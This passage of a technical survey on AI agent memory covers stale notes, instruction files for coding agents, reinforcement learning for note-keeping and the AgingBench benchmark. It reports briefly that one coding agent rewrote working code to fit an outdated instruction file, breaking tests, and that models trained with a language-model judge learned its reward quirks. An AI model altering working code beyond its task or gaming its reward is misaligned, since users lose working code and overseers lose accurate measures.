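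Current models probably make far fewer such mistakes than GPT-4o-mini. With a strong model that can read the original conversations, a review is probably worth doing, since OpenAI's scores rose so much. With a small model, or without the original records, editing single notes when something changes is safer. Any review should leave each note word for word unless it has a reason to change it, and should keep the previous version. A limit on how much one pass may remove is also easy to add. A program that blocked any update deleting more than a tenth of the notes would have caught the one that removed 86.

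## Getting the model to use the current note

An agent can have the current note in its store and still answer with an old value. This may happen because the prompt also contains an outdated version, or because the agent never opens the right note. In the STALE tests, models often accepted an outdated assumption in the question even when the prompt included the newer evidence.

### The old version next to the current one

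*When Retrieval Is Not Enough* (Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues, 2026) used a part of MemoryAgentBench that has 455 numbered statements and 100 questions. When two statements contradict each other, the one with the higher number is newer, and the prompt included this rule. For each question, a keyword search picked statements up to a fixed number of tokens. These always included the newest relevant statement, so the model, Qwen2.5-7B, always had the right answer in its prompt.

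| Tokens of retrieved text | Average number of statements | Correct, all 100 questions | Correct, the 74 questions with an older version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 | 45% | 26% |
| 128 | 9 | 40% | 20% |
| 256 | 17 | 36% | 16% |
| 512 | 34 | 32% | 12% |

Longer prompts lowered accuracy, which is consistent with context rot, but old versions of the statements lowered it more. With about four statements in the prompt, the model correctly answered all 26 questions whose answers had no older version, but only a quarter of those whose answers did. On a larger set of 2,310 statements, accuracy fell from 69% at 64 tokens to 58% at 512.

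To compare the effect of an outdated statement with that of an unrelated one, Poikarayil and colleagues wrote two four-statement prompts for each of the 74 questions. One contained the newest statement and three unrelated ones. The other replaced one of the unrelated statements with the outdated version. Accuracy then fell from 100% to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, and from 100% to 87.8% for Qwen3-14B, from 2025. In all 50 new errors, the model gave the outdated value.

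These figures probably overstate the problem for an assistant's notes. The benchmark creates updates by changing real facts, so the outdated value is often the true one. For example, one statement says that Pierre Beaumarchais wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, and a later one says that Thomas Kyd did. Both models answered "Thomas Kyd" when the Beaumarchais statement was missing, so their general knowledge didn't override the notes on its own. But it may have pushed them toward Beaumarchais when the notes contained both names. This wouldn't happen with a note about the day of a budget meeting, because the model has no prior knowledge of it.

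### The same first note, 66 points apart

StaleBench avoids most of this bias because its newest value is the real one. The two models tested also knew few of the facts beforehand. Without notes, Qwen2.5-14B answered 8.8% of the questions correctly and GLM-4.6 answered 24.4%. For each of the 468 questions, Murshed gave each model the first five notes that a method returned, first without dates and then with the year of each statement. In the table, the first figure in each pair is for Qwen2.5-14B and the second is for GLM-4.6.

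| What the store keeps and returns | Current value first | Old and current value both in the five | Correct, no dates | Correct, years shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, most similar first | 46.4% | 97.4% | 55.8% / 61.1% | 95.9% / 95.7% |
| Everything, newest of the most similar first | 92.5% | 97.4% | 32.9% / 67.7% | 95.7% / 94.4% |
| Everything, with names matched in the question | 98.9% | 99.8% | 32.7% / 68.4% | 98.3% / 95.7% |
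| One note per fact, with names matched in notes and question | 98.9% | 0% | 98.3% / 97.9% | 98.3% / 97.2% |

The methods in the last two rows returned the same first note for every question and differed only in the other four. The store that kept everything filled those four places with older versions of the same fact. When the notes had no dates, this lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 65.6 points and GLM-4.6's by 29.5. Qwen2.5-14B even scored lower with the current value ranked first than with plain similarity search, which ranked it first less than half the time.

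The order of the notes explains part of this. Putting the newest note first lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score by 22.9 points compared with plain similarity search. When Murshed reversed the same list, so that the newest note came last, the score was 13.9 points higher than with similarity search. The notes had no dates, so the model may have assumed the last one was the newest. When each fact had only one note, reversing the order changed none of the model's answers.

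Retrieval scores can therefore rank a worse memory system above a better one. The last two methods tie on the usual score, which is how often the first result is right. Another common score, whether the right note is anywhere in the first five results, favours the method with the worse answers, because a store that keeps everything always contains the current value. Murshed compared methods in pairs and checked which score predicted the better answers when the notes had no dates. The share of questions with the current value ranked first predicted the wrong method in 13 of 42 comparisons, while contamination did so in only 2. Among methods a developer might use, the counts were 3 and 0 of 24. Deleting the answer from the store also lowers contamination, so Murshed always reports it together with the other scores.

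Mem0's older release had the same problem. Matching names in the question helped it only when the program also kept only the newest note on each subject. With name matching alone, the five note slots filled up with different versions of the same fact, and Qwen2.5-14B's share of correct answers fell from 72% to 57%.

### Remove old versions, date them or sort them

Dating the notes is the remedy with the least overhead. Adding years raised Qwen2.5-14B's score on the most contaminated prompts from 32.7% to 98.3% and used only a few extra tokens per note. But the store has to supply correct dates. Graphiti returns the period for which a fact held. Mem0 returns only the times when the store created or changed an entry, and a note that Mem0 has updated can keep the details of the message that first created it.

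A model also has to use the dates. The statement numbers in Poikarayil and colleagues' test worked like dates, and the prompt explained them, yet Qwen2.5-7B chose the outdated value more than half the time. Dates seem to be enough for models of moderate size when neither value looks more plausible than the other, but a developer with a small model shouldn't rely on them.

Removing old versions from the prompt relies on good detection of notes about the same fact, rather than on the model's skill. It is the better choice when the dates are missing or unreliable, or when the prompt has room for only a few notes. The old versions can stay in the archive, and the program can add them, with their end dates, when someone asks about the past.

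Removal also settles a conflict once, so the model doesn't have to settle it again at every question. *MoM* tested this with pairs of reports that placed one object in different locations, with no hint of which was right until a later check. When the store recorded the conflict and then its outcome, the model answered 97.9% of the questions correctly after the check. With the raw reports, the model noticed the conflict 96.4% of the time before the check but answered only 57.1% of the questions correctly afterwards.

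Sorting notes is easy, but their order is a weak cue to which one is current. Murshed's reversal test covered only one model, and another might interpret the order the opposite way. A program that sorts notes should also date them and add a heading stating that the latest comes last.

All these remedies assume that the newest version is the valid one, which isn't always true. Dana may want short replies about work and long ones about travel, and a rule that keeps only the latest preference would lose one of them. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) covers conflicts like this, where the answer depends on the context, the source or the period. They are hard to detect: a program that looked for opposing words found only 18% of the sets of notes that contained such a conflict.

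Shared stores have a similar problem when several agents write to them. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) replaced "the last write wins" with more cautious fixed rules that run without a language model. Wrong overwrites fell by 68% on one test and 45% on another, partly because the new rules left more cases undecided.

### Letting ordinary code pick the latest

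Choosing the highest of several version numbers is trivial for a computer program, so it seems wasteful to ask a language model to do it. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this idea on the same kind of numbered statements from MemoryAgentBench. Their method has three steps:

1. A keyword search fetches the ten most relevant statements.
2. A language model lists every statement that answers the question, with its number and its answer, and doesn't choose between them.
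3. Ordinary code returns the answer with the highest number.

Reddy and Challaram compared this with answering directly from the same ten statements, and with a version in which the model also made the choice. They used GPT-4o-mini on 100 questions at each of four history lengths.

| Method | Average over all lengths | Longest history (262,000 tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Model answers directly | 67.2% | 61% |
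| Model lists candidates, then picks the newest | 76.0% | 82% |
| Model lists candidates, code picks the newest | 78.0% | 82% |

An earlier version of the paper was titled "Don't ask the LLM to track freshness". The results don't really support that advice, because nearly all of the gain came from making the model list the candidates before one was chosen. Given a clean list, the model usually picked the right one. The direct answers also ran at a higher temperature, which makes a model's output more random, so the listing step may account for less of the gain than the table suggests.

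Reddy and Challaram applied the method to questions that take several steps by splitting each question into single steps and resolving the conflict at every step. On the longest history, GPT-4o-mini then got 27% right and GPT-4o got 41%. None of the 22 systems with published results had passed 7%.

Listing didn't help on LongMemEval's questions about changed facts, where the histories are ordinary chats with dates. The direct method got 29 of 45 right and the listing method got 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Listing can also discard a valid candidate. On the numbered statements, the direct method was right and the listing method wrong on 10.5% of the questions, while the reverse was true on 21.3%.

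Code is still worth using when notes have reliable dates, because it applies the same rule every time and a developer can test it. For the budget meeting, the model would list "Tuesday, recorded 27 February" and "Thursday, recorded 3 March", and the code would return Thursday. Current models that reason before they answer may well make such a list without being asked, which would reduce the gain.

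### Notes that are always in the prompt

A program can put notes at the top of every prompt or let the agent fetch them. The most widely used notes of the first kind are the instruction files that software projects keep for coding agents, called CLAUDE.md for Anthropic's Claude Code and AGENTS.md for many others. The program loads this file, which typically contains coding conventions, build commands and a project description, at the start of each session.

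Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, measured the effect of such files. They ran four agents on 138 real tasks from 12 projects with developer-written instruction files, which averaged 641 words, and on 300 tasks from projects without one. The models were from 2025 and included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Developer-written files raised the success rate by about 2%, which could be due to chance, while files written by a language model lowered it slightly. Model-written files raised the cost per task by 20 to 23% on average, and developer-written files raised it by up to 19%.

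The agents followed the instruction files. They used uv, a tool that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more code, which caused much of the extra cost. Descriptions of the project didn't help them find the relevant code sooner. One model, GPT-5.1 Mini, searched for the instruction file and reread it, sometimes repeatedly, although its text was already in the prompt.

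Not every study found higher costs. *Does the Agent's Map Match the Territory?* (2026) cites one in which AGENTS.md files reduced running time and output tokens. It seems safest to limit permanent notes to what the agent can't easily find for itself, such as an unusual convention or a user's preference.

The length of the file and the position of a rule in it seem to matter less than developers assume. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rule tested was to begin every function with a particular comment, which no agent did without the rule. Compliance was between 60% and 68% whether the file had 25 lines or 500, and between 62% and 68% whether the rule came at the top, in the middle or at the end. A contradictory rule in a second file made no detectable difference. The test can't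 rule out effects of a few percentage points, and adding a comment is easier than following most rules.

Compliance did fall as a session went on. The odds that the agent added the comment dropped by an average of 5.6% with each further function it wrote. The effect was strongest when the agent built an analytics page. In that task's component files, 98% of the first three functions had the comment, 66% of the next twelve, and 14% of those after that. Compliance didn't decline steadily on another long task. McMillan noticed the decline while analysing the data and hadn't planned to test for it, so it needs a separate study.

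### Notes the agent has to open

Fetching notes on demand keeps the prompt short, but the agent has to decide to look. How often it looks varies greatly with how it learns that the notes exist.

Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules*, gave agents bugs to fix in 49 open-source projects that have written rules for AI contributions, without mentioning the rules in the task. When the program didn't load the relevant file automatically, the agents opened it in 12 of 347 runs (3.5%). The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

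Agents in one study were much more likely to read a project's rules in a local file than at a web address. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026) gave four models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.7 Flash, the web address of the project's contribution rules and told them to read the rules before starting. The agents tried to fetch the rules in 28.9% of runs and got any of the text in 12.6%, because some attempts failed for technical reasons such as limits on output length. When the same rules were in a local file, the agents opened it in 91.6% of runs. The rate also varied with the program running the agent, and Kimi K2.5 opened the local file in 43% of runs with one program and 91% with another.

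Agents open files most reliably when the program gives them a dedicated tool for it. In *Learning by Doing* (2026), agents had a tool for reading skills and used it in 93 to 100% of tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5, at its lower effort settings, skipped the skill in 4 to 7% of the tasks on one benchmark and passed only 16 to 18% of those. Those tasks may have been harder, so the low pass rate doesn't prove that skipping the skill caused the failures.

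Some systems use a separate agent to fetch the notes, and that agent can look in the wrong place. In an example from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), such an agent tried to open a skill file, got an error, and read the user's profile instead. It opened neither the main memory file nor the dated record of the event. The model doing the task therefore received a few lines on the user's values and working style, but not the title prefix and section name the task required.

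An agent may open a note and still not follow it. Dang and colleagues' agents complied with 64 to 67% of the applicable rules when the rules were in a local file, compared with 56 to 58% when they had only the address. *Demystifying Agent Skills* (2026) found that agents misapplied or ignored the guidance in 10% of the cases where they had a skill. Often the guidance was sound, but the agent missed a condition or applied the guidance where it no longer held.

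Keeping some notes in every prompt and loading the rest on demand limits both problems. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) keeps an index of the most important notes, at most 1,024 characters long, in every prompt. It loads a longer index when the task calls for it, and the agent searches the detailed files only when it needs them. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that several load the top-level instruction file at the start and add a folder's own file when the agent first opens something in that folder. Hermes attaches the folder's file to the result of a tool call, which leaves the cached part of the prompt unchanged.

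### Repeating a note when it matters

A note works better when the model receives it at the moment of use than when the model read it a hundred steps earlier. In the tests with a year of memories, GPT-5.3-Chat did far better when the relevant memories appeared only when needed than when they were always in the prompt. Repeating a rule late in a session might also counter the decline that McMillan measured, though McMillan didn't test this.

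The nearest evidence comes from Yang and colleagues, who tried several ways of reminding agents to disclose that an AI had helped write the code. In one version, the instruction file included a general sentence that contributions must follow the project's AI policy. In another, the file quoted the rule itself. In a third, the program checked the finished work and sent one message naming the rule the agent had broken.

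| Agent's model | No help | General reminder | Rule quoted in the file | Failures fixed after one message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23% | 14% | 20% | 81% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 17% | 31% | 60% | 55% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40% | 60% | 76% | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 37% | 77% | 97% |

The last column covers only runs in which the agent had broken the rule without help, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The late message also told the agent that it had made a mistake, which a repeated note wouldn't do. A specific rule works better than a general reminder for most of these models, and a program that checks the result can catch much of what the agent missed. GPT-5.3-Codex gained least from the message because it often named the wrong company as its maker.

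Reminders were much less effective when the rule conflicted with the user's request. Some projects ban AI contributions altogether, and no agent declined the work on its own. When the instruction file quoted the ban, only GPT-5.5 declined, in 3 of 30 runs. After a message that named the ban, Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew its work in 7 of 30 runs, the most of the four agents.

### An outdated note with the rank of an instruction

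A permanent note does the most harm when it is out of date, because the model may follow it over what it can observe. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file called for one convention and all the existing code followed another. For example, the file might require `print` for status messages while the code used a logging library. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's Codex CLI with GPT-6 Sol each added a feature to every project.

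The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices and the code in 4.2%. Claude Code reported the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but followed the file anyway. Codex CLI changed working code to match the file in a quarter of its 80 runs, which broke the original tests in 17 cases.

Xu and Wu trace this to how the two sources reach the model. The program inserts the instruction file as a message from the user, and Claude Code adds that the model must follow it exactly. The code arrives as the result of a tool call. Developers train models to rank tool results below instructions so that a sentence hidden in a web page can't take control of an agent. The same ranking favors an outdated line in the instruction file over the code.

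Xu and Wu reversed the outcome by adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, which applies to every project. It told the agent to follow the existing code wherever it disagreed with the documentation, and to report each disagreement. The agents then followed the code in 91.4% of their choices, and all the tests passed. But in all 40 projects, the documentation was the outdated source. If a team has just adopted a new convention and hasn't yet changed its code, the same sentence would lead agents to copy the old one. Both agents reported the disagreements in every run, and such reports would at least let someone notice the problem.

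The experiment concerns coding conventions, and nobody seems to have repeated it with facts about a user, but the same ranking probably applies to them. If a program copies "Budget meeting: Tuesday" into the instructions at the top of the prompt, the model may give that note more weight than a calendar entry, fetched through a tool, that lists the meeting on Thursday. The developer can guard against this with a heading above the notes, such as "True on the dates shown; newer messages and calendar entries take precedence".

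## Training models to manage their own notes

Prompts and reminders can steer a model, but models follow them unevenly. Without training, o3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used the pruning tool in *Memory as Action* unreliably, and most of the deletions that 20 models proposed in DyadMem's test were wrong. *Memory-R1* (Yan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a wrong deletion. Andrew says he has adopted a dog named Buddy, and later that his new pup is called Scout. An untrained model using Mem0's four operations took the second statement as a contradiction, deleted two notes about Buddy and added one about Scout, so Andrew now seemed to have only one dog. After training, the model rewrote the old note to cover both dogs.

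### Rewarding a note for what happens later

The simplest way to train a model is to show it examples of the right output. This works for the format of a tool call, and *Verifiable Memory* uses it as a warm-up to teach that format. It works less well for deciding what to keep, because somebody would have to label every decision, and whether a decision was good depends on questions that come later.

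Reinforcement learning doesn't need such labels. The model attempts a task several times with some randomness, a program scores each attempt, and training makes the choices in the better attempts more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes applying this to memory by treating writing, reading and deleting notes as actions like any other and basing the reward on whether the agent completes its task.

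Most of the methods below use a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same task. An attempt with reward rᵢ gets the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Four attempts with rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0 get advantages of +1, +1, −1 and −1. Training makes every choice in the first two attempts more likely and every choice in the other two less likely. If all four attempts succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

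### The credit problem

An attempt can contain hundreds of choices but may earn only one reward, which makes it hard to work out which choice caused a success or failure. This is called the credit problem. Suppose an agent deletes its note about the budget meeting in session 3, keeps excellent notes for twenty sessions, and fails in session 24 because Dana asks about the meeting. Training on that failure makes the good notes less likely along with the deletion. If Dana never asks and the agent succeeds, training makes the bad deletion more likely. Over many attempts these errors tend to average out, because harmful deletions turn up in failed attempts more often than good notes do, but this takes longer when more choices separate the cause from the effect.

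*Memory-R2* (Yan, Bahloul and colleagues, 2026) describes a further difficulty caused by notes. By session 10, two attempts that began identically have different notes. A careless edit in the attempt with better notes can lead to more right answers than a careful edit in the other, and GRPO would then reinforce the careless edit.

### Memory-R1: one turn at a time

Memory-R1 largely avoids the credit problem by training on single turns of a conversation. GPT-4o-mini builds a temporary store from the preceding turns, and the model being trained chooses an operation for the new turn. A second model, whose weights stay fixed, then answers a question using the resulting store. The reward is 1 if the answer exactly matches the correct one and 0 otherwise, so a bad deletion can lower the reward immediately. The drawback is that the model never has to work from notes it wrote earlier.

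In a separate stage, Yan and colleagues trained the answering model to select the useful notes from 60 search results. Training used only 152 questions from LoCoMo, the set of long conversations on which Fu and colleagues tested SoMem. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, the full system answered 62.7% of the test questions correctly, compared with 45.7% for Mem0's prompted procedure.

Reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that gain. A version trained to imitate GPT-5's choices, without rewards, scored 58.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B, imitation reached 61.1% and reinforcement learning 61.5%. Much of the improvement also came from reading the notes better, since the Llama system's score fell to 47.8% when an untrained model answered the questions.

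The gains on changed facts were small. Yan and colleagues tested the trained system on LongMemEval, which includes the 78 questions about changed facts that Patel also used. It answered one to five more of these questions correctly than the untrained version, depending on the model and the training method. The trained system's notes were also unreliable in other ways. In one example, the untrained model deleted the fact that a woman liked turtles, while the trained model kept it alongside her allergy to them but listed cockroaches as reptiles in the new note.

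### Memory-R2: comparing attempts from the same store

Memory-R2 trains one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, both to extract facts and to edit the store, over conversations of up to 32 sessions. The model makes 16 full attempts at each conversation. For about half of the sessions, Memory-R2 also takes the store as it stood just before the session in one of those attempts, reruns the session from there four times, and compares the reruns only with each other. Because the reruns start from the same notes, differences in their rewards come from what the model did in that session.

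The reward is the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones, minus a penalty if the notes grow beyond a set share of the conversation. Training used two LoCoMo conversations with 328 questions, starting with 8 sessions per conversation, then 16 and then 32. The table shows results on the test conversations, with the large open model GPT-OSS-120B answering from the notes.

| How the model was trained | Correct answers | Required evidence missing from the store |
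|---|---|---|
| Full method | 87.1% | 6.7% |
| Without the reruns | 82.8% | 10.2% |
| With 32 sessions from the start | 46.0% | 46.5% |
| Only the editing of notes | 81.2% | 16.1% |
| Only the extraction of facts | 52.9% | 56.5% |

Starting training with short conversations added 41 points, while the fairer comparison added about four. Early in training the model makes many mistakes, and over 32 sessions these ruin the stored notes before the model can learn anything from the later sessions. When a trained 7-billion-parameter model answered, Memory-R2 scored 81.0%, against 61.5% for Memory-R1 on the same base model.

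Memory-R2 leaves part of the credit problem unsolved because it scores each session on the questions whose evidence comes from that session. If the model deletes a note in session 20 that it wrote in session 3, any resulting wrong answer counts against session 3, unless the question also draws on session 20. Rerunning session 20 doesn't reveal the damage either, because the reruns are also scored on session 20's questions. Judging by its formulas, the method often misses deletions that cause errors much later, which are the kind of mistake that makes credit hard to assign.

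The prompt's instructions give old information some protection. They allow a deletion only when a new fact proves the old note false, "not merely outdated". If a fact is outdated, the model should update the note and keep its existing content. In the prompt's own example, "John works as a software engineer" becomes "John became a teacher, left software engineering". This is close to invalidation, and it keeps past facts available for later questions. But the prompt also limits a note to 20 words, so a note can't hold all the former days of a meeting that has moved eight times.

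The reward does not enforce the deletion rule, and the training data barely test it. Patel points out that LoCoMo has no separate category for changed facts.

### AgeMem: extra rewards for tidy notes

In AgeMem (Yu, Yao and colleagues, *Agentic Memory*, 2026), the agent that does the task also manages its own notes and prompt. The agent has six tools. Three add, update and delete notes, one retrieves them, and two summarise or filter the prompt. In each training task, the agent first meets some facts in casual conversation, then the program clears the prompt and sends distracting messages, and finally the agent gets a question it can answer only if it saved the facts.

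AgeMem assigns credit crudely, giving every step of an attempt the same advantage. To make up for this, it rewards the agent for storing useful notes, updating or deleting notes, retrieving relevant ones and keeping the prompt short, as well as for answering correctly. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the agent scored 54.4% when trained with the full reward and 50.9% when rewarded only for correct answers.

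Before training, Qwen2.5-7B never updated or deleted a note in the HotpotQA test. After training, it made about 13 updates and 8 deletions per hundred tasks. Training can therefore get a model to use tools it would otherwise not use, but these counts don't show that it maintains notes well. HotpotQA questions are about fixed facts from Wikipedia, so nothing in the task goes out of date, and rewarding edits might make them more frequent whether or not they help.

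AgeMem trained Qwen2.5-7B only on HotpotQA, but the model also did better on four other sets of tasks, such as household chores in a text-based simulation. Its average score with the memory tools across all five rose from 33.4% before training to 42.0% after.

### UMA: judging a store by several questions

A reward based on one question depends heavily on which question comes up. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Remember*, reduce this dependence in their system, UMA, by using several questions. A model reads a long text in pieces and takes notes without knowing the questions, then answers them from the finished notes. The reward for each note-taking session is the average score on those questions, plus a smaller reward for valid tool calls. The model therefore can no longer do well by saving one fact that happens to be asked about, but a deletion that ruins one answer in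 ten lowers the reward only a little.

The same model learns to take notes and to answer questions, and it can also search the original text. Qwen3-4B, trained this way, averaged 75.9% on 13 tests. Training the two skills separately gave 64.7%, and training without a note-taking phase gave 62.6%. Results differed widely between tests.

| Test | Searching the text, no notes | UMA before training | UMA after training |
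|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 tests | 53.5% | 59.7% | 75.9% |
| Sorting questions into fine categories | 14.0% | 20.0% | 75.0% |
| LoCoMo | 54.0% | 44.3% | 46.6% |
| LongMemEval | 59.6% | 48.6% | 51.6% |

Most of the gain came from classification tasks, in which the model has to work out rules from examples. On the two sets of long conversations, which are closest to a personal assistant's work, training added two to three points and UMA still did worse than a plain search.

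Zhang and colleagues also built a test called Ledger-QA, in which the model tracks a user's spending over as many as 500 conversations. UMA's average score rose from 30.5% to 38.2% after the general training, and to 53.0% after training on similar ledgers. With 500 conversations, the score was still only 25%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the actions in a session get the same credit, so UMA can't distinguish a good edit from a bad one made alongside it.

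### Supersede: rewarding the current value

Patel then trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, to keep better notes, using 2,000 artificial conversations of six to eight sessions each. In one, the user has recently settled in Chicago, talks about a trip and a new book, and later mentions moving to Atlanta. The model kept notes in the same way as in the earlier comparison of history with notes, and received a reward of 1 if its final answer gave the current city. Patel then tested it on the 78 real LongMemEval questions, which it had not seen in training.

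The score rose from 7 correct answers to 13, or from 9.0% to 16.7%. This gain could be due to chance, but judging that requires knowing how many questions changed in each direction, and Patel gives only the totals. If the model kept all seven earlier successes and gained six, a paired test gives a probability of about 3% that chance would produce such a lopsided result. If it gained eight and lost two, the probability is about 11%. The scoring program also accepts partial matches, and Patel found that it had credited a few near misses.

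Neither calculation accounts for randomness in training, and a second run could end higher or lower. Patel points to the steady rise from 7 correct answers at step 100 to 10 at step 150 and 13 at step 175, but these results all come from the same run, so they don't replace a second one. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment with several runs, as Patel plans to do.

Using a larger model helped far more than this training did. GPT-4.1-mini scored 57.7% from its notes without the training, on the same questions with the same scoring. Training of the smaller model stopped early because the model had learned to solve nearly all the artificial conversations, so harder ones might have improved it further.

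### Task success or currency

Patel contrasts this reward for the current value with earlier rewards for task success. In the run itself, the two are nearly the same, because the correct answer to a question about a changed fact is the fact's current value. Supersede differs from the earlier work mostly in its choice of training questions.

The software can also penalize answers that give an outdated value. Patel didn't use this penalty in this run, but the table shows how an illustrative penalty of 0.5 would affect answers about the budget meeting.

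| Answer | Reward for a correct answer only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| "Thursday" | 1 | 1 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 |
| "Tuesday" | 0 | −0.5 |
| "Thursday, moved from Tuesday" | 1 | 0.5 |

With the penalty, a confident outdated answer scores lower than an admission of ignorance, which suits most users. But the scoring program checks for the old value anywhere in the answer, so it also penalizes a correct answer that mentions the move. A model trained this way might learn to leave the past out of its notes altogether. Training on questions about both the present and the past would better preserve the history.

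Models learn the quirks of their reward. When Yan and colleagues rewarded Memory-R1's answering model using a language model's verdicts instead of exact matches, its score from that judge rose from 57.5% to 63.6%, but its answers grew long. When asked whether two men had studied together, it explained in a full sentence, while the version trained on exact matches answered "Yes".

### Other tools and larger models

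The choice of tools can matter more than the reward used in training. Luo, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agent Memory Post-training*, trained Qwen3.5-4B on shopping, programming, web research and machine-learning tasks too long to fit in its prompt. One version kept its notes with ordinary file commands, which are common in the code that models are trained on, and another used AgeMem's six tools. After the same amount of training, the version with file commands completed 54.4% of the test tasks and the version with AgeMem's tools completed 25.3%. The untrained model completed 17.4%.

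The model with AgeMem's tools tried them in only 53 of 261,941 responses. Luo and colleagues found that the model was already more likely to output file commands before training, which seems a good explanation. The experiment tested AgeMem's tools but not its whole method, because it rewarded the model only for the task and left out the extra rewards for good notes. More than two thirds of the gap between the two versions came from the shopping tasks, and they tied on programming.

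The saved files improved the model's success rate, which fell by 14 points when Luo and colleagues blanked the files the first time the program cleared the prompt. One file was useless from the start because the model had saved a template without filling it in. The model recovered by rereading its unfinished code, which was still on disk, and finding the bug there.

These notes last for a single task, so the experiment provides little evidence about facts that change over months. It also doesn't show how a model trained on one kind of store would perform with another. Memory-R1 and Memory-R2 generalized to new conversations, but each used the same store and operations as in training. Developers who train a model on one set of tools should expect to retest it after changing them.

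The trained models were also small, mostly between 3 and 14 billion parameters, and larger ones may have less to gain. In Memory-R1's comparison of three Qwen2.5 models, training raised the word overlap with the correct answers by 16 points at 3 billion parameters, 12 at 7 billion and 7 at 14 billion. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, Luo and colleagues' trained 9-billion-parameter model solved 27.6%, compared with 22.0% for a 122-billion-parameter model without this training. But the smaller model's training included programming tasks, so some of its lead probably comes from skill at programming.

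It is harder to judge what training contributes to the largest commercial models. Patel describes the memory systems of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as closed, with no published method or benchmark.

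## Testing a memory system and finding which step failed

Developers have to test a memory system because they can't see inside the large companies' closed systems, and reading an open system's code doesn't show how well it works. They give the agent some facts, change a few of them, and ask questions many sessions later. A low accuracy score shows that something is wrong but not what to repair.

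AgingBench, the benchmark in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, does the most to separate the causes of failure. A team at the University of Texas at Austin published it in May 2026 and has since rerun it with newer models. It tests ten memory systems and six models on six kinds of assistant (for research, daily life, project decisions, software planning, a notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email), in over 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each.

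### Four kinds of decline

In the main experiments, a program plants facts in 50 sessions of ordinary chat, about 122,000 tokens in all. For instance, the user asks for help booking a library study room and gives a membership number. At ten points between session 8 and session 50, the program freezes the memory and a model answers questions from it. Fixed rules compare each answer with a key. The team measures four kinds of decline:

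- Loss in rewriting is the share of planted facts that are missing from the store at session 50.
- Crowding is the drop in accuracy between sessions 8 and 50 on facts the store still holds. The user's library number has to compete with an uncle's and a cousin's.
- A missed revision is a changed fact for which the model gives some version other than the current one.
- Maintenance damage is the extra loss of stored facts after an operation on the agent itself. Here, the team replaced the model that writes the notes.

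The table shows the first three for the newest model from each company in the test. Each pair gives the figure for GPT-6 Luna first, then Claude Haiku 5.5. Lower figures are better.

| Memory system | Lost in rewriting | Crowding | Missed revisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the raw history | 0% / 0% | 37 / 29 points | 54% / 56% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 0% / 0% | 27 / 20 | 59% / 52% |
| Notes the agent edits itself | 9% / 1% | 3 / 3 | 6% / 4% |
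| Summary rewritten every session | 56% / 60% | 21 / 24 | 13% / 35% |
| Latest session plus a summary | 97% / 88% | 17 / 23 | 4% / 13% |
| A-Mem | 0% / 0% | 36 / 24 | 74% / 48% |
| MemoryOS | 0% / 0% | 22 / 22 | 85% / 81% |
| LightMem | 1% / 0% | 23 / 26 | 52% / 61% |
| SimpleMem | 0% / 0% | 11 / 4 | 9% / 6% |
| Mem0 | 8% / 24% | 18 / 27 | 35% / 22% |

Systems that keep everything don't lose information by rewriting it, but they often return an outdated value or one that belongs to someone else. The two that rely on summaries have the opposite problem, losing information when they rewrite it. The team correctly concludes that no system is best on every measure, but SimpleMem and the self-edited notes come close with these two models, so a developer could reasonably start with either.

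Two features of the test exaggerate the differences. The summaries were limited to about 2% of the history's length, while the self-edited notebook had no limit. Each changing fact also took 24 values in 50 sessions, so the user switched coworking spaces about every other session. Most facts about a real user change far less often. In longer runs with six values per fact, GPT-6 Luna gave the current value 97% of the time by searching the raw history. With 30 values, it did so 32% of the time because one search could no longer return them all.

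Crowding is hard to notice in use. When GPT-4o-mini answered from a search of the raw history, it rarely answered "I don't know." As the history grew, it more often gave another person's value in a normal sentence.

### Notes against the full history

AgingBench also allows a fairer comparison of notes with history than Patel's test, where the notes field held 300 characters. In AgingBench, the model adds, rewrites and deletes individual notes after every session. The table shows accuracy at session 50 on facts that never changed.

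| Model | Full history in the prompt | Self-edited notes | Search of the raw history |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 19% | 58% |
| GPT-5 nano | 32% | 18% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 79% | 88% | 62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 94% | 87% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97% | 92% | 69% |

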